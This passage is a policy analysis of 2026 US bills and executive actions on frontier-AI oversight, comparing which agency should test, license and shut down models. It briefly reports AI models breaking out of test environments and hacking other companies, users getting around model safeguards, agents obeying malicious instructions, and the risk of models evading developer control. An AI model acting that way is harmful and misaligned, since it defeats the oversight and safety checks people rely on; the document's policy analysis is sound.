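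Testing before release cannot find every problem, as Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued. Ho wants lawmakers to combine testing with reports of harmful incidents after release, according to Biometric Update. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework included such reporting. S. 2938 defines an "adverse AI incident" at length but does not require developers to report one. If our example model helped someone attack a water system six months after its release, the secretary might first learn of the attack from the news, but could then demand the company's records.

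## Which agencies do the bills of 2026 name?

While S. 2938 was pending in the Senate, the executive branch began reviewing frontier models without a new law. As Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Their position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities Bullock calls unprecedented.

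### What the executive branch did first

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Our example company could therefore refuse to submit its model. The order also spread work across many agencies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it required the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse together. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure could use the clearinghouse to coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws.

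The Commerce Department took a harder line the same month by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which is how export officials tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular product. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models, and it came after researchers discovered that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills calls it the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule to do so in January 2025, but Commerce dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

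The letter shows how quickly a department can act when it already has the legal power, as Commerce does over exports through BIS. But an export license is permission to send something abroad, and does not by itself stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Americans.

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A request has less legal force than a license requirement, but a company that knows Commerce can send such a letter has good reason to agree.

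In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose main job is to coordinate the intelligence agencies. The task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has passed no law that requires such audits or specifies who is qualified to do them.

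CAISI is still formally part of Commerce. But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff answered to the White House, an arrangement that had raised concerns about the center's independence. The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By the end of the year, then, the White House and the intelligence director had much of the influence over frontier models, while Commerce had the formal power to require a license.

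### Licensing without a statute

Some observers see the administration's current approach as a licensing system that Congress never created. Hashim and colleagues write that a December bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize that approach.

The comparison fits companies' likely behavior better than it fits the law. If our example company planned a release in December 2026, its lawyers would probably advise it to talk to officials first, because officials who objected could respond with an export restriction. But the June order rules out mandatory licensing, and the export rules rest on a 2018 trade statute that was not written for AI models. The company could still release its model to American customers without anyone's approval.

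An informal license can also be worse for a company than a formal one. A White House request has none of the protections in the Romney group's bill, such as a deadline and an appeal, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. The public cannot judge whether officials treat rival companies alike if it never sees the standard they apply.

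### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order.

The draft relied on CAISI and its director. It also contained a federal program for testing models, but *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the program as voluntary, so our example company could have stayed out of it.

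CAISI was a natural choice because it was already testing frontier models. But it still had no basis in statute, so Congress would be giving lasting duties to an office that was not itself permanent. Obernolte's separate bill would solve this by writing CAISI into law and authorizing money for it. The House science committee approved that bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

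Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption of state laws. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

### The FRONTIER Act's under secretary

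On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill on frontier AI with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. They developed it as part of the same framework as the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives oversight to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

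The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, without the Senate confirmation that the Romney group's bill required. The Constitution allows Congress to let the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers, and doing so would save months of waiting for a Senate vote. But senators would have no chance to question the candidate about ties to the industry, and the official would owe the job entirely to the secretary.

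The under secretary would write the regulations, keep a public register of developers, receive incident reports and license independent verification organizations. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. They would cover the contents of a developer's safety framework, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties.

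A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that Congress would be creating an official with hardly any office. It notes that the under secretary would not need Senate confirmation and that the bill never mentions CAISI. The sponsors' own *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, supports the criticism. It covers all nine sections of the bill without mentioning a budget, a staff or special hiring powers for the under secretary, all of which the Romney group had provided for.

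The sponsors may have expected private auditors to do most of the technical work, but someone in the government would still have to decide whether the auditors' tests were sound. The secretary could lend CAISI's staff to the under secretary, since CAISI and the under secretary would be in the same department, but a later secretary could withdraw the staff.

### Auditors for the largest companies

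The July bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the under secretary take more efficient training methods into account. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, and raising it would exempt more models.

Above the threshold, a company's duties depend on its size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

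If our example company had spent $4 billion, it would be a large developer. It would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor once a year to check that it was doing so, and report serious safety incidents. It would also have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day of release. It would not need anyone's approval, and no licensed auditor would have to judge whether its framework was good enough. The company could pass the yearly audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed the framework and met the under secretary's minimum requirements.

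If the company had spent $12 billion and had enough revenue, it would also have to retain an independent verification organization. The auditor could see the company's records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. To get a license, the auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The under secretary would approve the plan and could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

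The FRONTIER Act defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus's safety case relied on much the same comparison, but the bill would have a private firm make it. The firm would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every test result.

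A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Romney group had mostly left out this last case, loss of control.

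The bill also treats existing knowledge differently from the Romney group's test. Information does not count toward the risk if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Our example company could excuse its model's advice on toxins by showing that a textbook gives the same advice, but not by showing that a smaller chatbot does. In the Romney group's test, smaller models counted toward the baseline.

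If the auditor found a weakness, the company would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it would respond. The auditor would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that response was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the company would have to send the under secretary a report with the main findings and the auditor's opinion. None of these steps would delay a release.

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of an organization called Fathom, defended this approach in an endorsement that the website Capitol Releases reproduces with Trahan's announcement. He argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so Congress should create a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, an auditor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the company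 and been ignored.

Auditors would be much less accountable to victims. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only over deaths or serious injuries that it had caused through willful misconduct, not just careless testing, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would leave the under secretary as almost the only person able to punish a bad one, which makes the office's limited capacity a bigger problem.

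### Who could stop the model

Neither the auditor nor the under secretary could block our example model. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. In the Romney group's bill, the under secretary made the first decision and the secretary heard the appeal.

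The commerce secretary would make the final decision. The Senate confirms commerce secretaries, but senators probably judge nominees on trade and business rather than on AI. If the secretary had published methods for judging the risk in question, the decision would have to include a technical assessment that used them.

Besides banning a model's release, the secretary could suspend its development or the company's internal use of it, which the Romney group's bill did not allow. The secretary could also let our example company offer its chatbot to the public but forbid it to publish the weights, or restrict the model to certain customers. Such partial orders would restore some of the flexibility that the Romney group gave up when it dropped its tiers of licenses.

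According to the sponsors' summary, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum in the Romney group's bill, and willful violations would be crimes.

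The word "imminent" might not limit the secretary much, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present for years before it causes any harm, so a secretary could argue that any model with a serious flaw qualifies. A company would reply that the harm itself must be close, and the court would have to decide.

These emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors were therefore giving this power to Commerce alone, excluding even the White House. An administration might still restrict a model through export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign policy.

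### Homeland Security's emergency power

On the same day, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give an emergency power to a different department (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off.

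A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The president nominates the department's secretary, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Representative Ted Lieu said the bill was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm".

Romney and Nicholas Reese had both brought up Homeland Security earlier. The department makes more sense for this bill than for a licensing system, because it already responds to emergencies. If our example model began attacking water systems, the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be among the first to know. But models would still need to be tested before release, even if the department had the power to respond to emergencies.

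The requirement would also be hard to meet for open models, since a developer cannot switch off other people's copies. On a strict reading, the bill would prevent any developer it covers from releasing its model weights.

If Congress passed both July bills unchanged, two departments could claim the power to stop the same model. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce the exclusive right to act on an imminent catastrophic risk, and the emergencies Lieu and Moran had in mind would often involve such a risk. Congress would have to decide whether one department should defer to the other.

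### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues compare the updated bill with two newer proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have done so in several areas.

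The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organizations. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3. It would require companies to get approval from an existing department before releasing an advanced model. Altman had asked for a full licensing system of this kind in 2023, but with a new agency to run it.

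Independent verification organizations, not the government, would test the models, as in Trahan's bill. If our example model fell under the bill, the company would need an auditor's assessment and then the regulator's approval. A small regulator might be tempted to approve whatever the auditors recommended, because it would have no test results of its own to compare with theirs.

Schiff had explained his reasons for legislation in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, an argument many senators had made at the first hearing in 2023. He also said that developers were losing control of AI agents that worked together. He liked the idea, drawn from the debate about AI companies, of placing truly independent monitors inside them to evaluate risks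 and report on them. He argued that Congress would have to require this by law so that it applied to every company. These reasons for close supervision would fit a regulator in almost any department.

### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and published a discussion draft in early December. The draft would also place people inside the companies, but these people would work for the government. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals.

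The evaluators would test a model before the company released it and before the company used it internally. In both 2024 and 2025, MIRI wanted oversight to begin this early.

Our example model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require developers to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

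CAISI began as an office for voluntary testing, so these powers would greatly expand its role. They would also make its independence more important. If its staff took instructions from the White House, a president could use the limits to slow down one company and spare another, or set no limits at all. The sponsors promise both strong government oversight and due process.

The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. This is similar to Hawley's preference for lawsuits in 2023. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even when evaluators miss something.

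The sponsors explained why they wanted government evaluators, but not why the evaluators should work for Commerce. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy liked the idea of bringing in "an outside set of eyes". Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings, and said the sponsors were still looking for advice on the text.

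The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this as the draft's biggest problem. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, the largest training runs would be about eleven times bigger by the time the evaluators started work. Until then, the secretary could stop a model in an emergency but would have no reports from evaluators inside the company to show that an emergency existed.

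### A new department, or better coordination

In September, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department's head would not report to the commerce secretary. A permanent ban strengthens the case for the Cabinet-level body that Marcus had wanted, because Commerce might be reluctant to forbid the industry's most ambitious goal.

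Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a broader approach in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Cantwell meant them to guide the executive branch as well as Congress. Like the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, hers has no legal force.

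Cantwell also worked with a Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They sent a letter to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the growing cyber threats from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Neither man works for the Commerce Department, which suggests the two senators thought the decisions were being made elsewhere.

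### Why Commerce and not the security agencies?

Trahan has argued for Commerce over the national security agencies. The choice became more urgent after Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the task force, since a law that named no agency might have left the work with the director.

Several provisions of the July bill would be awkward for an intelligence agency, because intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret and have little experience of regulating American companies in public. The under secretary would have to publish proposed regulations and consider the public's comments. Federal law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this procedure. Companies would have to publish their auditors' reports with sensitive passages removed, and the under secretary would settle disputes over the removals. State attorneys general could sign up to receive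 reports and could sue developers themselves.

However, those agencies know more about the threats, and they hold classified information that some weapons tests require. The July bill would let auditors hire subcontractors for specialized tests, and the under secretary could consult expert panels on particular risks before granting or revoking an auditor's license. But the bill omits the Romney group's rule that eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the NNSA, must lend staff to the Commerce office.

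The sponsors may also have chosen Commerce because members of Congress often prefer agencies that their own committees oversee, as Manchin did with the Department of Energy. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the July bill would require government auditors to report every year to that committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on the market for verification organizations. None of the sponsors has given this as a reason, but it would help explain why they keep choosing the same department for such different powers.

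## Is Commerce, Energy or a new agency best equipped for the job?

Sponsors have repeatedly chosen an agency without publicly comparing it with the others. Whichever one Congress picks will need people who can test models, enough money, access to classified information, experience enforcing rules, and some independence from both the AI companies and the White House, and no candidate has all five.

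### Who can test a model?

Commerce has the government's main AI testing team at CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people say the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, was the center's head of AI safety in July 2026.

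CAISI's team is small. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six groups, including one for cyberattacks and another for chemistry and biology, but gives no headcount. None of the groups was hiring at the end of September 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the center's 2026 funding of roughly $15 million would pay for at most about 43 such employees, with nothing left for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer.

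In September 2025, OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. That month CAISI also reported that agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models.

CAISI's later record is harder to judge because in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about its skill. Its lack of influence is a clearer problem. It apparently tested Anthropic's models days before Commerce restricted their export, but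 the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

The Department of Energy employs far more scientists, though most work on other subjects. A new agency would recruit from the same small pool as everyone else, probably including CAISI.

### How much money would it need?

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. ABC News counts only the money from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer includes the loan and puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

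Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. He called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Transformer attributes the low figure partly to a House rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

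Outside estimates are mostly higher than the $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. The Institute for Progress thinks $26 million a year would pay for a limited center that ran basic evaluations, but that doing everything in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan would take at least $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its larger version of CAISI would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

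Both organizations were estimating the cost of a center that tests models and advises the government, so enforcement would cost extra. BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for 2026, or about $408,000 per position. At that rate, 100 enforcement staff would cost a regulator about $41 million a year.

BIS as a whole has much more money than CAISI. It received $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. For 2027, it asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The Senate committee's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. But this money would be for export controls and BIS's other existing work, so BIS would need more if it also had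 to review AI models.

Energy has a much larger budget for computing. Running the main computing center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory costs $200 million to $300 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But scientists already use those machines, and S. 2938 authorizes no money, so testing under the bill would take computer time from other projects.

A new agency could charge fees to the companies it regulates. The advocacy group ControlAI suggests this in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, citing the FDA's fees as an example. Fees would make the agency less dependent on yearly spending decisions in Congress. But there are few frontier developers, so losing one could leave the agency short of money. The agency would be safer from pressure if companies owed the fee whether or not it approved their models.

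### Could it finish its reviews on time?

A deadline is useful only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. Federal rules give the government 90 days to decide on an export license application or refer it to the president. In a letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. The average wait had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS had processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about a fifth fewer than its annual average from 2019 to 2023.

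Warren is a critic of the administration, but other evidence supports her. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at BIS and reviews that took months. An average of 62 days is still within the limit, so the worst problem is the cases that drag on. Lack of staff may not be the only cause, since Warren also cited reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was delaying applications while he went through large numbers of documents. An AI office that left every decision to one under secretary could have the same bottleneck.

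Delays like these could keep safe models off the market under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, but could have let dangerous ones through under the Romney group's bill.

Epoch AI's projections imply nearly 60 new models above the threshold each year between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. If each one needed a review that kept five specialists busy for 90 days, one team could finish four a year, and the agency would need 15 teams, or 75 people. At the Institute for Progress's cost figure, they would cost about $26 million a year, more than Obernolte's bill would authorize for the whole center. The 50 special hires in the Romney group's bill could have handled about 40 models a year.

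These numbers are rough, and many models might need only a short review. But if every fine-tuned version required its own review, the agency would need many more staff or a quick way to clear small changes.

### Who has the secrets and the secure computers?

Energy's clearest advantage is that its weapons laboratories are already equipped for classified tests. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has also worked with the AI developer Anthropic, which announced in August 2025 that it had built a classifier together with NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

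That project is good evidence that NNSA can help with nuclear risks. It is weaker evidence that Energy should oversee frontier AI, because NNSA worked as a partner and had no power over Anthropic. NNSA could do the same work for a regulator in another department. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with the agencies that know most about them, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

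The laboratories' supercomputers may matter less than Energy's supporters suggest, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best AI chips would be enough for a government testing cluster, while xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000. Testing agents that work for days at a time could require more chips, but Commerce could probably still afford them.

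Protecting the cluster from foreign spies would be much harder. The memo recommends a facility cut off from outside networks and built to "Security Level 5", the highest level in a guide by the research organization RAND to protecting model weights. The memo warns that if the government can't build one in time, it won't be able to examine models' internals without an unacceptable risk of theft.

Until such a facility is ready, the Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI to borrow classified computers from Energy's laboratories. Energy could therefore start sensitive tests sooner than Commerce or a new agency could alone, though either might get the same access through an agreement with Energy. Congress could make that access more reliable by requiring Energy to provide it.

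### Who knows how to enforce rules?

BIS has the most relevant experience. Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Its recent settlements include $252 million from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software. Its agents also helped bring criminal charges against three people over a scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips.

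Even so, Kessler told the committee that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He wanted to raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669. If Congress also gave BIS oversight of frontier AI, the same investigators would have to divide their time between the new cases and chip smuggling.

Some of this experience would carry over to AI. BIS knows how to build a case against a large technology company, negotiate a settlement and work with prosecutors. But many of its cases concern goods or software that went to the wrong customer abroad. To enforce the Romney group's bill, officials would have had to decide whether a company's tests and safeguards were good enough, and BIS would have needed technical help with that.

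CAISI could help, but it has never enforced anything. Commerce's testers and enforcers therefore work in different agencies, and the bills that create a new under secretary would add a third office. Putting all three in one department makes it easier to order them to cooperate, but Congress would still have to specify who tests, who decides and who investigates.

The Energy Department regulates private companies in only a few fields. It sets efficiency standards for appliances and can fine manufacturers that break them. American companies also need its permission to share certain nuclear technology abroad. Neither task involves judging whether a software company may release a product to the public. That inexperience would matter less under S. 2938, since the department would not decide on releases, but someone would still have to prove that a developer had withheld its training data or weights.

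### How long would a new agency take to start?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a recent example of a new agency. Congress created it in July 2010 to protect people who use banks, credit cards and mortgages. It took over powers from older regulators a year later and announced its first public enforcement action two years after the law passed. The bureau had advantages that an AI agency might lack, including money from the Federal Reserve and staff who moved from other agencies.

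An AI agency whose head needed Senate confirmation could face delays like those at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Senate Republicans blocked the first nominee for director, Richard Cordray, because they wanted to change the bureau's structure. Until President Barack Obama appointed him without Senate confirmation in January 2012, the bureau could not use all of its powers over companies other than banks. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013.

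If an AI agency took two years to bring its first case and training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would be 25 times bigger by then.

A new agency can start faster if it is built from an existing office. In October 1974, Congress passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the commission opened in January 1975 with staff from the old Atomic Energy Commission. ControlAI's proposed agency would similarly grow out of CAISI, but CAISI could supply only a few dozen people, none with licensing experience.

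Expanding an existing office would also take time. The Federation of American Scientists expected the larger CAISI it proposed to need at least 18 months to reach full capacity, partly because of the secure computers required. Commerce's advantage is that CAISI could keep testing models in the meantime.

### Can Congress still make a regulator independent?

In 1935, the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could create a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had removed.

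As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, who can therefore dismiss them at will. Executive power includes making binding rules for companies, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court.

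The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But an AI regulator that licensed and fined developers would use much the same powers, so Congress probably can't protect its leaders from dismissal. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

This weakens ControlAI's proposal, which predates the ruling. Its agency would have a commission whose members served staggered terms, and neither party could hold a majority of more than one. The staggered terms are meant to prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once, but after *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the whole commission on the first day in office.

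Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to make a decision. At least one member of the other party would have to agree.

The president could respond by dismissing the two opposition members. The three remaining members could not cast the four votes the commission would need to act. If developers needed a license, none could get one, which would put pressure on the president to fill the seats. If the commission had only a veto, it could not block any model, and a president who disliked regulation might be content to leave the seats empty.

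A body that worked for Congress might keep more independence. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO already works this way. A similar office could test models that developers offered and publish the results, which the administration has stopped CAISI from doing. If it licensed or fined companies, it would probably be using executive power.

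The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head, such as the under secretary proposed in the July FRONTIER Act. The answer may make little practical difference, because the president could order the commerce secretary to dismiss the under secretary and could dismiss the secretary for refusing.

CAISI's recent history shows how little protection an office inside a department has. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

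In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Critics told ABC News that officials might change or play down the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. Moving the center to Energy would not settle this argument, because the energy secretary also answers to the president.

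### What do outside experts recommend?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a larger CAISI that would stay inside Commerce and have 80 to 150 technical staff. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call urgent meetings of senior national security officials. The best argument for this plan is that CAISI already has skilled staff and working relationships with developers. The main objection is that companies and officials can ignore it. The federation's memo leaves new legal powers for later study, so a bigger CAISI could give accurate warnings about a model and still be unable to stop its release.

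ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes an independent agency that would license training runs above 10^25 operations, data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, and applications built on licensed models. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Licensing training runs would let the agency act before a model was finished, and its leaders would have no other industry or mission to attend to.

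One objection to a new agency is that it would have to take on a huge caseload while it was still hiring. A license would be required for data centers that can perform 10^17 operations per second. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together reach that speed, so the requirement would cover many data centers that have nothing to do with frontier models. The threshold in Biden's executive order was a thousand times higher. Congress could solve much of the caseload problem by raising the thresholds, but the loss of protection from dismissal is harder to fix.

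ControlAI also accepts that Congress might leave the regulator in Commerce, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or create a body like CFIUS. It advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to Energy, State or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), two people familiar with talks in the House science committee told Transformer. Obernolte's bill would order a narrower study of whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within Commerce. Energy's supporters can point to its weapons expertise and secure facilities. Commerce's supporters can reply that Energy could lend both to Commerce,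 while another department would find it harder to borrow BIS's enforcement experience.

Supporters of a move also worry that Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But Energy has a similar conflict, since it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and wants their models for its research.

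Advocates of an interagency body argue that no single department understands every risk. A formal committee might also improve on the way the administration handled Mythos. Transformer describes a struggle for influence in which the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to restore access to Anthropic's models. A law could specify which departments have a vote and require them to give reasons.

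Export licensing shows why a vote might be necessary. Other departments already review applications to BIS, but their officials told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed license conditions they had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. GAO also found that reviewers needed easier access to information about the applications. An AI committee would need to share classified and commercially valuable test results, and each department would need someone who could understand them before the deadline.

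## What became of each proposal, and why has none become law?

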